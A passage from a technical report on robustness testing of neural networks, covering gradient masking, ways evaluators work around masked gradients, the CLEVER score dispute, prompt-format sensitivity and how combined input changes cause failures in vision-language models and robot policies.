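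Regions also outnumber the points of any practical grid. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space of an untrained network with N ReLUs crosses about N²/2 regions. With 192 ReLUs that is about 18,400, so a 31 by 31 grid would reach at most about 5% of them. The untested regions matter only if some contain failures, and we can't tell from the count alone whether they do.

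### Gradients at different inputs

Depth can also make the gradient at one input useless as a guide to the gradient at another. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks with a single input and 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The gradient changed gradually across inputs in the network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

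Their explanation counts paths through the network. Suppose each input activates half of the ReLUs in every layer, and a quarter of them are active for both of two inputs. A path through L layers carries a signal only if every ReLU on it is active. That is true of (1/2)^L of the paths for one input and (1/4)^L for both inputs, so the correlation between the two gradients is

(1/4)^L / (1/2)^L = 1/2^L

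For 24 layers, this is about one in 17 million. Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, preserve much more of the pattern. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 such layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of about 0.1, or about 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1.

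The analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. It also concerns typical pairs of inputs, but two inputs in the same linear region have identical gradients, however deep the network is.

### Saturation and plateaus

Many attacks differentiate a loss instead of the margin, and the loss can be flat where the margin still has a slope. Classifiers usually turn their scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j). The derivative of cross-entropy, the usual loss, with respect to the scores is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If rounding makes the correct class's probability exactly 1 and the others exactly 0, the whole gradient is zero.

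*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in ballot-reading networks that had no added defence. The experimenters ran projected gradient descent on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000. For a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the empty ones. The smaller network gave empty bubbles an average probability of about 10^−21 of being marks, which 32-bit arithmetic can still represent. A probability rounds to exactly zero only when the scores differ by roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers.

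A tester can avoid this plateau by differentiating the margin of the raw scores, since the last layer before the softmax is linear. *Busting the Paper Ballot* recommends a similar fix, a loss based on differences between raw scores.

Other plateaus are real features of the model. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found "stable regions" in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Small changes to these numbers hardly affect the output within a region, but the output is highly sensitive to them at the boundaries. The regions became more sharply defined with more training and in larger models. They also appeared to be much larger than linear regions, which suggests that most kinks inside a plateau have little effect.

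A gradient measured in the middle of such a plateau would be small and correct, but it would not show how far away the boundary is. Janiak and colleagues found that similar prompts tend to share a region, which is mildly reassuring for someone who tests rewordings. But their experiments changed the model's internal values, so they don't establish how many words a user could change before crossing a boundary.

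### Rounding, resampling and labels

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. If a program rounds pixels to these levels before the network runs, the margin becomes a step function of the unrounded pixel values. Its derivative is zero on every step and undefined at every jump, even if the network itself is highly sensitive.

Rotating or shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel raises a related problem, because the software has to compute new pixels from old ones. If it copies the nearest old pixel, the image stays the same over a range of small movements and then jumps. If it interpolates between neighbouring values p₀ and p₁, a shift of t pixels gives (1 − t)p₀ + t p₁. The interpolated value has a usable slope, with a kink at every whole pixel.

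Turning scores into a label adds another jump. The label stays the same until the margin reaches zero, so the label's derivative is zero almost everywhere. Accuracy on 1,000 test images moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so its derivative is also zero almost everywhere. Grid tests still work with labels alone, but they lose the information in the margin.

### Results that change between runs

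The same input can give different margins on different runs. Some models draw random numbers while producing an answer. Rounding can also cause differences, because computers round after each addition and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0.

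This variation can make the error in a finite difference larger than the slope it is meant to estimate. If the margin has random noise with standard deviation σ, a two-sided difference with step h has an error of about σ/(√2 h). When σ is 0.01, the error is about 0.07 for a step of 0.1 and about 7 for a step of 0.001.

Worst-case grids are likely to overcount failures instead, as they do when a grader makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the average margin is 0.3 at all 775 points of a grid and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each run has a 0.13% chance of failing, but the chance of at least one failure on the grid is about 65%. The tester should rerun the worst point several times to see whether that combination is unusually harmful or scored low by chance.

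### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a fragile model look robust to a gradient search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences whose design causes it. Some put a step with no usable derivative in front of the network, so the gradients were missing or wrong. The paper's term for these is "shattered gradients", which is also used for the separate problem of gradients losing correlation as networks get deeper. Other defences changed the input or the network at random, so a gradient from one run was misleading for the next. Others used such long computations that gradients shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

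They found a way around each problem:

- For rounding and similar steps, they ran the real step forwards but treated it as the identity function when they computed the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It works because the processed image is close to the original.
- For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random choices.
- For very long computations, they rewrote the input in terms of other variables, so that the gradient did not have to pass through the long computation.

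"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks reduced accuracy to 9% or less for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not mask gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

### How testers detect masking

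Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One gradient step does more harm than many.
- An attack without gradients beats one with full access to them.
- Some images survive an attack with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds failures that gradient search misses.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

These signs show that a search is weak, but not always why. On Engstrom and colleagues' rotations, ten random draws beat 200 gradient steps even though the standard networks had no defence. Some masked models also show none of the five signs, so *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

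Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the search for such problems into six automatic checks:

| Check | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | A step without a usable derivative | BPDA |
| The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | Randomness or a very rough surface | Average over the randomness |
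| The search passed through a failure but returned a later point that passes | Faulty attack software | Keep the worst point visited |
| The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the progress | The search stopped too early | More steps or larger ones |
| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | The stand-in leaves out part of the defence | Include the whole defence |
| An attack with no size limit fails | The search is stuck on a plateau or in a dip | A different loss |

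The third problem affected projected gradient descent in four widely used software libraries. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software tests, which can find known faults but can't prove that none remain.

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, compares gradients with finite differences in ten random directions per image. It reports mismatches of about 0.001 to 0.01 as evidence against gradient masking. However, the slope in a random direction is very small. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a gradient of length 1.67 (the median in *DRIFT*) typically gives a slope of about 0.004. If the mismatches are absolute differences, they are similar in size to the slopes. Comparing gradients with finite differences along the gradient direction would be more informative.

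*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of a quantum attention model, requires four conditions on one example per model:

- A gradient attack with a very large limit must succeed.
- A gradient-free attack must not beat the gradient attack.
- The gradient attack must beat a random change.
- The worst loss must never fall as the limit grows.

All 50 of the paper's evaluations passed, but the last condition can't fail because the worst point from each smaller limit is carried over to the next. When the gradient attack was run separately at each limit, the loss rose consistently in only 35 of 40 distinct cases.

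*Auto-ART* (2026) flags gradient masking when at least two of three signals appear: an average gradient length above 0.1, a large gap between the results of attacks with and without access to gradients, and gradients that are sensitive to noise. The first signal is odd because masked gradients are often too small. A network whose gradients are exactly zero, like the ballot readers, could show at most one signal, the gap between attacks, so *Auto-ART* would not flag it.

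Other researchers try to measure masking instead of only detecting it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) measures how much gradients vary when a little noise is added to the input. These measurements describe how hard the surface is to search, which isn't the same as robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, reached this conclusion about measurements taken along an attack's path, and found that the number of steps before the model failed separated robust from fragile models more clearly than those measurements did.

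The safest tests include an attack that doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack, a standard test from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines three gradient attacks with a random search and counts an image as a failure if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack's version for randomised models has only gradient attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomised group of CIFAR-10 networks that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and attributes this to gradient masking.

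### The dispute over CLEVER

Researchers disagreed about whether masking also undermines scores that don't depend on any attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed such a score, CLEVER. It estimates the safe distance, the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant, in four steps:

1. Choose a rival class, draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, and compute the gradient of the score difference at each.
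2. Keep the length of the longest gradient, and repeat until there are 500 of these maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes the maxima of quantities that have an upper limit, and take its upper end as the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the score difference at the image by this constant. If the result is above 5, report 5.

Computing a CLEVER score takes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the size of the changes that a strong attack needed to fool three ImageNet networks. A safe distance can't be larger than a change that fools the network. But the score was larger than the attack's change on up to 25% of images for Inception-v3, usually by a small amount, and on up to 4% for the other two networks. So CLEVER was not a reliable lower bound even without masking.

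Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that gradient masking can inflate the CLEVER score without limit. In one example, the input to a fragile network is first rounded using h(x) = ceil(cx)/c. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER gives the network the highest possible score, as if it were constant. CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which the rounding function lacks, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, random points almost never land on one, and the sampled gradients are still almost always zero.

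The exact Lipschitz constant would not be much use here either. The real distance to failure has barely changed, but the two constants give very different safe distances. If each ramp takes up a millionth of a step, the ramp's slope is a million times the original, so the exact constant gives a safe distance close to zero. The sampled constant is zero, so it gives the longest distance allowed.

Goodfellow added that rounding in a computer turns every varying function into a series of flat steps, and that saturated units can accidentally make gradients exactly zero. CLEVER's output does not show when this happens.

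Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intended the score for engineers with full access to the network, who can use BPDA to compute gradients as if the rounding step were absent. CLEVER also works on the network's raw scores, which avoids softmax saturation, and its random samples are likely to escape a small masked area around the image. When the researchers added coarser colour levels or JPEG compression to an ImageNet network and used BPDA, the CLEVER scores fell by 19–28% instead of rising.

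The reply answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about a masking step may be able to remove it. The reply offers no way to detect a problem the user doesn't know about. Weng and colleagues say the CLEVER score is reasonable "unless backpropagation fails". The ballot readers show that a loss gradient can vanish in an ordinary network, though CLEVER would avoid this failure because it uses raw scores.

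*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a method that gives proven bounds, and CLEVER's Lipschitz constants were about 1% too low on average. But at one point in the training of a network with 3,000 ReLUs, CLEVER returned about 127, while its estimates at all other points were below 4. The proven bounds showed that 127 was wrong. This error makes the safe distance too short, which is less dangerous than making it too long, but nobody could have identified it from CLEVER alone, so a user might want a separate check.

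### Words and prompt formats

Text has no small changes in the mathematical sense. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and nothing lies between one token and another. The model first converts each token w into a list of numbers, its *embedding* e(w), and a tester can differentiate the margin with respect to those numbers. The first-order estimate of the effect of replacing w with w′ is

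∇m · (e(w′) − e(w))

The tester can't make the step from one word to another smaller, so the slope-based estimate may not be close. Suppose an embedding e is a single number, the current word is at 0, its replacement is at 1, and the margin is 1 + 0.5e − 2e². The slope at 0 predicts that the replacement will raise the margin to 1.5, but running the model gives −0.5, so the estimate misses a failure. A gradient search can make the opposite error by finding a failure at an embedding that belongs to no word, which no user could type.

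Embedding gradients are still useful for choosing which inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token question has about a million single-token replacements. One backward pass estimates the effect of each, and the tester can then run the model on the 100 that look most harmful.

For a prompt's layout, such as its punctuation and spacing, testers usually search instead. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) introduced FormatSpread, which uses a grammar to generate formats that mean the same thing and that an ordinary user might choose. It then chooses which formats to test further by Bayesian optimisation, and estimates the lowest and highest performance across the generated formats. The 2023 measurements don't carry over to current models, but FormatSpread doesn't need access to a model's weights, so a tester can repeat it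 on a new model.

The gap between the best and worst format is a difference between two average accuracies, so the grid accuracy over all the formats can't be calculated from it. Grading can also exaggerate the gap. If the grader accepts only the letter "B" and one format leads the model to write "the answer is B", accuracy falls although the answer is the same. The tester should regrade a sample of the failures by meaning before attributing them to the model.

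### Failures between grid points

A grid can miss any failing region narrower than its spacing. The 775-point grid for rotations and shifts has angles 2 degrees apart. If an image fails only within a half-degree interval at a random position, a grid angle falls in that interval 25% of the time. If the failing region is also a quarter of the spacing wide in both directions of shift, the grid has a (1/4)³ chance of finding it, or about 1.6%. 775 random draws would find it about 2.5% of the time, because many grid points lie on the outer edge of the search range.

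Halving the spacing of all three factors raises the grid's chance of finding a failure to 12.5%, but on a large grid it takes nearly eight times as many runs. The failing points may not form a single region. Engstrom and colleagues found images on which the model failed at angles that were not next to each other.

Failure also doesn't have to grow with strength. For example, using interpolation to shift an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by half a pixel averages each black stripe with a white one, which turns the image uniformly grey. Shifting it by a whole pixel leaves the stripes sharp. A grid of seven evenly spaced shifts from −3 to 3 pixels tests only whole pixels, so it misses the problem. A grid of five evenly spaced shifts over the same range includes −1.5 and 1.5, so it finds the problem despite having fewer points.

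### Remedies and what they cost

A wider finite difference can measure the overall slope of a staircase-shaped response. Suppose the margin would fall at a rate of 1 without rounding, but rounding breaks the strength into 255 steps. A two-sided difference with h = 0.001 gives a rate of either 0 or about 2, depending on whether a jump lies between the two points. With h = 0.1, the result is within 2% of 1. The method needs two runs per factor and misses any detail narrower than the gap between the two points.

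Averaging over random noise does something similar for many inputs at once. For noise of standard deviation s,

∇E[m(x + sξ)] = E[m(x + sξ) ξ] / s

where ξ is a list of standard normal random numbers. The right-hand side uses only the model's outputs, so it works across jumps. Averaging ordinary gradients is more efficient when the margin is continuous, but on a staircase it only averages zeros. Estimating the slope from outputs takes many more runs when there are thousands of inputs, because the noise in the other inputs obscures the effect of each one.

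A tester can also smooth the whole model by replacing the margin at each input with the average margin over nearby inputs. The smoothed surface is easier to search, but it can hide narrow failures. Suppose the margin is 1 everywhere except in a range of width 0.02, where it is −1. If the tester averages over a window of width 0.2, the lowest smoothed margin is 0.8, so the failure no longer shows. The smoothed surface can still guide a search, as long as the tester runs the original model at the points the search finds. A passing result on the smoothed surface applies to the deployed system only if that system uses the same averaging, which requires running the network many times for each answer.

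Gradient-free search avoids masked gradients. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a random search that needs only the model's scores. On one model where masking defeated projected gradient descent, a single run of the search reduced accuracy to almost zero. Randomness in the model can defeat this kind of search too, since the tester can't tell whether a change to the input or chance lowered the score. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that simple randomised groups of masked networks easily resist such attacks. Averaging several model runs at each point helps, but it multiplies the number of runs needed.

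When a test varies only a few factors, the tester can save runs by refining the grid only where the margin is low. Suppose a test has 31 angles spaced 2 degrees apart. Adding points every 0.2 degrees on both sides of the five worst angles takes at most 90 more runs, for a total of 121, while using the finer spacing everywhere takes 301. But the tester will miss a narrow failure between two angles with high margins, because they won't refine the grid there.

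## Can changes that are harmless alone cause failure together?

A model that handles each of several changes alone often fails when they occur together. In one study of questions about images, two models each failed at least one test of combined changes on more than a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly under each change alone. Most failures of this kind probably don't require the changes to interact. Two changes can each reduce the model's margin for the correct answer without eliminating it, and their reductions can add up to the whole margin.

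### The four-cell comparison

To tell whether two changes interact, a tester runs the model four times: with neither change, with each change alone and with both. Call the four margins m₀₀, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁. If the two effects simply add up, the margin with both changes will be

m₁₀ + m₀₁ − m₀₀

The interaction is the difference between the real margin and this prediction:

I = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

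A negative value means that the changes reinforce each other, and a positive value means that they partly cancel out.

*VLTest* uses the prediction to sort joint failures in which the model passed the other three runs. If the prediction is above zero, the separate effects would have left the answer correct, so the case is an *interaction failure*. Otherwise it is an *additive failure*. Here are three made-up cases and the two-strength example from the first section:

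| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Additive prediction | Interaction | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up exactly | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | Additive |
| Effects partly cancel | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | Additive |
| Effects reinforce each other | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | Additive |
| Two-strength example | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −2.4 | 0.8 | −3.2 | Interaction |

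An additive failure can include a large interaction, as when the effects reinforce each other. Calling the failure additive means only that the model would have failed even without the interaction.

### The verdict depends on the scale

Suppose a tester records only passes (1) and failures (0). If the model passes with neither change and with each change alone, but fails with both, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Every such failure gives the same value, so pass-or-fail results can't separate failures where the two effects add up from failures where the changes interact.

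Whether a failure counts as an interaction can depend on the scale, even when both scales are continuous. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, with a score difference of 4 in favour of the correct one. Each change alone lowers the difference by 2.5, and both together lower it by 5, to −1, so on this scale the failure is additive. The probability of the correct answer is 98% with no change, 82% with either change alone and 27% with both. Adding the two separate drops in probability predicts 65% for both together, which is enough for a correct answer, so on the probability scale the failure counts as an interaction.

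Whether two changes appear to interact on average also depends on the scale. If accuracy is 90% under one change and 80% under another, TestifAI's product rule predicts 72% when both are applied, while adding the two losses predicts 70%. A measured accuracy of 72% would therefore count as independence under the product rule but as an interaction under the additive rule.

There is no single correct scale for measuring an interaction. If each change lowers the margin both with and without the other, some rescaling of the margin will make the interaction in those four runs disappear, so a tester should choose the scale before looking at the results. The margin on raw scores is a sensible default because failure is always at zero and large effects aren't capped. Probabilities, accuracies and failure rates must stay between 0% and 100%, which may prevent two large effects from adding up fully.

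### Forty single changes and 400 joint ones

M3-Test scores each test as pass or fail, so it measures how often models fail on combinations of changes that they pass separately, whatever the reason. Wan and Wang tested four models with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters on 1,500 questions from three public collections. Each question had 40 single-change tests, 20 that changed the image and 20 that changed the wording, and 400 joint tests. The joint tests reused the same images and wordings, so a model that passed all 40 single-change tests had already handled both parts of every combination separately.

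| Model | Questions passed in original form and under all 40 single changes | Joint runs that failed | Questions that failed at least one joint test | Questions that still failed somewhere after passing all 25 corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 28.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 25.8% | 11.4% |

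The percentages for joint tests cover only the questions in the second column. Qwen2.5-VL answered about 1,072 of the 1,500 original questions correctly, and the single-change tests exposed failures on about half of those. The joint tests exposed failures on another 155. Single-change tests found most of the fragile questions, but an engineer who ran only those tests would have judged these 155 to be robust.

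The failures were concentrated on certain questions. Qwen2.5-VL failed 1,111 joint runs, spread over 28.7% of the 540 questions, or about seven failures for each affected question. If the failures had been scattered independently over all the questions, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one.

These percentages also depend on how many combinations the tester runs. When Wan and Wang kept only three kinds of image change and three kinds of wording change, leaving 144 joint tests, the affected share fell to an average of 16.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15.1% for Qwen3-VL. Testing a larger set of changes would probably have revealed more failures than the full 400 tests did.

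A more accurate model can be less safe under joint changes. Over all joint runs, Qwen2.5-VL was slightly more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 (67.3% vs. 66.6%), yet it failed at least one combination on a larger share of its accepted questions. Replacing a model can also introduce failures on questions the old model passed. Qwen2.5-VL passed every test on 385 questions, but Qwen3-VL, though more accurate overall, failed at least one test on 78 of them. For 36 of the 78, the failure appeared only in the joint tests.

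### Did the failures happen again?

Because so few runs failed, chance errors could account for many of the affected questions. Wan and Wang reran every recorded joint failure of the two Qwen models, along with an equal number of passing runs on the same questions. About 90% of each model's failures recurred. Of the passing runs, 0.27% failed when rerun on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.64% on Qwen3-VL.

The count of affected questions was more stable than the individual failures because a question counts as affected if any of its combinations fails. On the rerun, 151 of 155 affected questions failed again for Qwen2.5-VL and 161 of 170 for Qwen3-VL. If the original question and both single changes must also pass again, 148 questions remain for Qwen2.5-VL and 157 for Qwen3-VL, or 27% and 24% of those that had passed every single-change test.

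The reruns did not cover the whole grid, so they may have missed questions that would fail on a second attempt. The few passing runs that turned into failures came from questions already known to be fragile, so they don't give a failure rate for other questions.

Grading errors also had a small effect. The two researchers hand-checked failures from questions on which only one joint test had failed, and they upheld 80% of those failures. Qwen2.5-VL had 37 such questions, so rejecting a fifth of them would reduce its number of affected questions from 155 to about 148.

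### Which combinations to test first

The 25 corner tests pair each kind of image change with each kind of wording change, both at full strength. They revealed failures on 92 of the 155 affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 107 of the 170 for Qwen3-VL. Testing all 100 combinations in which the image and wording changes have the same level revealed more failures, but 8.1% of the questions that passed those tests for Qwen2.5-VL and 7.1% for Qwen3-VL still failed elsewhere.

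These remaining failures don't show that a milder change can be more harmful than a stronger one of the same kind, because each strength level has its own random edits. The level-3 typos might damage the one word the answer depends on while the level-4 typos miss it. Blur and JPEG compression aren't random, but all five kinds of wording change are, and every joint test includes one of them. A single combination, with the image change at level 4 and the wording change at level 3, exposed failures on more than half of the Qwen2.5-VL questions that the corners had missed. To find out whether strength or chance is responsible, a tester could make each level contain all the edits from the level below, or draw many random versions of each level.

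Wan and Wang also compared different orders for running joint tests, with 25 tests per question. They skipped duplicate inputs, so testing the strongest changes first found slightly more affected questions here than testing the 25 corners alone. The table shows the share of affected questions found with each order.

| Order of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
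| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke the other three models | 80% | 80% |

On every model, even the best of the 64 covering arrays did worse than testing the strongest changes first. An array has to spread its 25 tests over all the levels, including mild changes, which cause fewer failures.

The order based on other models did best. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they had made the other models fail on different images. With only ten joint tests, this order found about 70% of affected questions, compared with about 30% for strongest first. It makes sense for an engineer who has already tested earlier models on the full grid. Collecting those results from scratch takes 327,000 to 420,000 model runs, which would usually be better used to test the new model.

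### Most joint failures in VLTest were additive

A tester needs the scores to find out how many joint failures come from interactions. *VLTest* includes them for six model-task pairs, covering three tasks: deciding whether a caption fits a picture, deciding whether a statement about two pictures is true, and answering questions about a picture.

Its image changes come from a program that compresses a picture into a grid of codes, replaces the most common codes with others and decodes the result. Its text changes are paraphrases with some words replaced. Compressing and decoding a picture can alter small details even when no code changes, and this alone changed the model's output on 4–9% of inputs in the tests. All four cells therefore use a decoded picture, including the two without an image change. If the text-only run used the original picture, damage from the decoding could look like an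 effect of combining the two changes.

For each of the six pairings, the experiment used 100 starting inputs and 1,000 joint runs per input. Between 9.1% and 19.7% of joint runs failed although both changes had passed alone. Another language model checked each reported failure, and human judges agreed with about 90–95% of the failures in a sample. These rates are far higher than the 0.3–1.05% in M3-Test, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because *VLTest* uses different kinds of changes and requires a model to pass only the two changes in the combination, whereas M3-Test requires it to pass all 40.

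Of 84,768 joint failures with usable scores, 16.5% were interaction failures and the rest were additive. The share of interaction failures ranged from 13.8% for PaliGemma, a question-answering model, to 22.6% for ViLT, an older model, on statements about two pictures.

The changes also often partly cancelled each other. In at least three-quarters of the failures, the interaction was positive, so the joint margin was less negative than the sum of the individual effects. This is surprising, since selecting only failed runs should favour combinations in which the changes reinforce each other.

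The main weakness of this evidence is that the scores come from models trained for one task each. *VLTest* found joint failures at similar or higher rates in Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (112–250 per 1,000 joint runs), but it doesn't separate additive failures from interaction failures. The proportion of each could be different in general-purpose models.

### Predicting joint failures from single-change scores

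If most joint failures are additive, a tester could predict many of them without running any joint tests, by recording scores instead of only passes and failures. In the first row of the four-cell table, A and B each reduce the margin from 1.0 to 0.4, so both pass on their own. But their combined reduction would be 1.2, which is more than the original margin, so the two together should cause a failure.

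With 500 altered images and 500 altered wordings, the additive rule would give a prediction for all 250,000 combinations from about 1,000 model runs. On the scored failures in *VLTest*, it would have predicted 83.5% correctly.

That figure doesn't include false alarms, because *VLTest* applied the rule only to combinations that had failed. The rule might wrongly flag many passing combinations, since effects that partly cancel make its predictions too pessimistic. For example, if two changes each leave a margin of 0.3, the rule predicts −0.4, but an interaction of +0.5 would make the real margin 0.1, and the answer would still be correct. It would be safer to use the predictions to decide which combinations to run first.

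*VLTest* measures each margin against the wrong answer that the model gave in the joint run, which a tester doesn't know in advance. If a question has many possible wrong answers, the tester would also have to add up the effects separately for each plausible one. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two possible answers.

None of this shows that gradients could make the same predictions, because the additive rule uses measured results of full-sized changes. Suppose the margin is

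m(a, b) = 1 − 1.2 max(0, a − 0.5) − 1.2 max(0, b − 0.5)

Each change alone at full strength leaves a margin of 0.4, so the additive rule predicts a margin of −0.2 for both together, which is exactly right. But the gradient at the origin is zero, so the first-order estimate misses both effects and gives a margin of 1. *VLTest* did not compare its predictions with gradients.

### When either change is enough to cause failure

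Some combinations cause failure because each change is already harmful alone. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They asked how much the risk of failure would fall if one corruption were removed from an image that had one or more. To avoid rerunning the robot for every case, they trained a second network to estimate this reduction from a single image.

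One experiment tested a policy called OpenVLA in simulation with both altered lighting and a different camera view. Removing only the lighting change lowered the estimated probability of failure by 0.04, removing only the view change lowered it by 0.19, and removing both lowered it by 0.86. The measured drop from removing both was 0.85.

Neither change was harmless on its own. The results imply that OpenVLA failed about 15% of the time with neither change and nearly every time with both. It failed about 85% of the time with only the altered lighting and about 96% of the time with only the altered view, increases of about 70 and 81 points. These effects can't be additive, because a rise of 151 points would take the failure rate above 100%. The strong non-additivity that the researchers describe was therefore unavoidable on this scale, and it doesn't show whether the changes would interact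 on a margin scale.

An engineer who fixed the failing robot's problems one at a time would find that the lighting hardly mattered and the view mattered only a little. In the two-strength example, removing either change restores a margin of 0.9, so an engineer who started with both would find that each mattered a lot. One-at-a-time tests can mislead whether the engineer starts with neither change or with both, so the engineer needs results for all four cells.

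π0.5, a newer policy, behaved more simply. It was sensitive mainly to blur, and the effects of its corruptions mostly added up. When only one change does much harm, there is little for the others to combine with. On both policies, the estimates are more reliable as a general pattern than as exact values, because the measured rates in simulation came from only about 20 test episodes for each corrupted condition.

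### Joint damage smaller than the sum

Average accuracy can make combined changes seem milder than they are. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take in text, pictures or video, and sound, damaging these inputs separately and together on 273 multiple-choice examples. On the four models they tested most thoroughly, the joint loss of accuracy was smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The average difference ranged from 0.94 to 22.62 percentage points, depending on the model and the inputs damaged. For Gemini 3 Flash, none of the 29 joint conditions was worse than the most harmful single corruption. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, three joint conditions were worse, by at most 1.09 points.

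The averages hide large differences between conditions. These are the losses for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, in percentage points, when words are missing from the text and the picture has added noise, at strengths of up to 70.

| Missing words | Noise | Loss from words alone | Loss from noise alone | Sum | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 70 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
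| 70 | 30 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 70 | 70 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 12.8 | 7.8 |

The joint loss is about twice the sum of the separate losses when fewer words are missing, and well below the sum when more are missing. These differences nearly cancel in the average, where the joint loss is 0.94 points below the sum and looks almost perfectly additive. In the third row, adding noise seems to help, since the loss from both changes is smaller than the loss from missing words alone.

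With 273 examples, each accuracy is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so no single row is strong evidence. However, all 14 models in the study did worse when heavy noise was combined with a few missing words than when it was combined with many. The models all answered the same 273 questions, so a quirk of those questions could have affected all 14. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely differently on a picture when the text is obviously damaged, but say their results don't identify the cause.

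Human checkers removed about a fifth of the altered pictures and sounds because people could no longer understand them. The rest may have been easier than average, which could make heavy damage look milder than it was.

Joint losses can also fall short of the sum for a simpler reason. Once a model gets a question wrong under one change, a second change can't add to the loss on that question. If missing words and noise each cause the model to miss the same ten questions out of 100, the separate losses add up to 20 points, but the joint loss is only 10. The combination could also cause it to miss another five questions that it gets right under each change alone, and the joint loss of 15 points would still be below the sum. So a joint loss smaller than the sum is compatible with many of the failures that M3-Test tests for.

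### How common are true interactions?

Only *VLTest* measures interactions on the margin scale, so any estimate depends heavily on it. Multiplying its rate of joint failures by the share that were interactions gives 21 to 26 interaction failures per 1,000 joint runs for all six pairings of model and task. An interaction failure is one where the separate effects predicted a pass. The tests deliberately favoured combinations in which each change had passed alone, so this rate doesn't estimate how often users will meet such failures.

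The other studies can't confirm or contradict that figure. M3-Test shows that joint failures affect many questions but records no scores. The failure rates for the robot policies and the accuracies from Kang and colleagues reflect both interactions between changes and the limits of the scales used. S-DeepONet, the heat exchanger model, failed far more often when three inputs changed than when one did, but several small effects could have added up to a failure without interacting.

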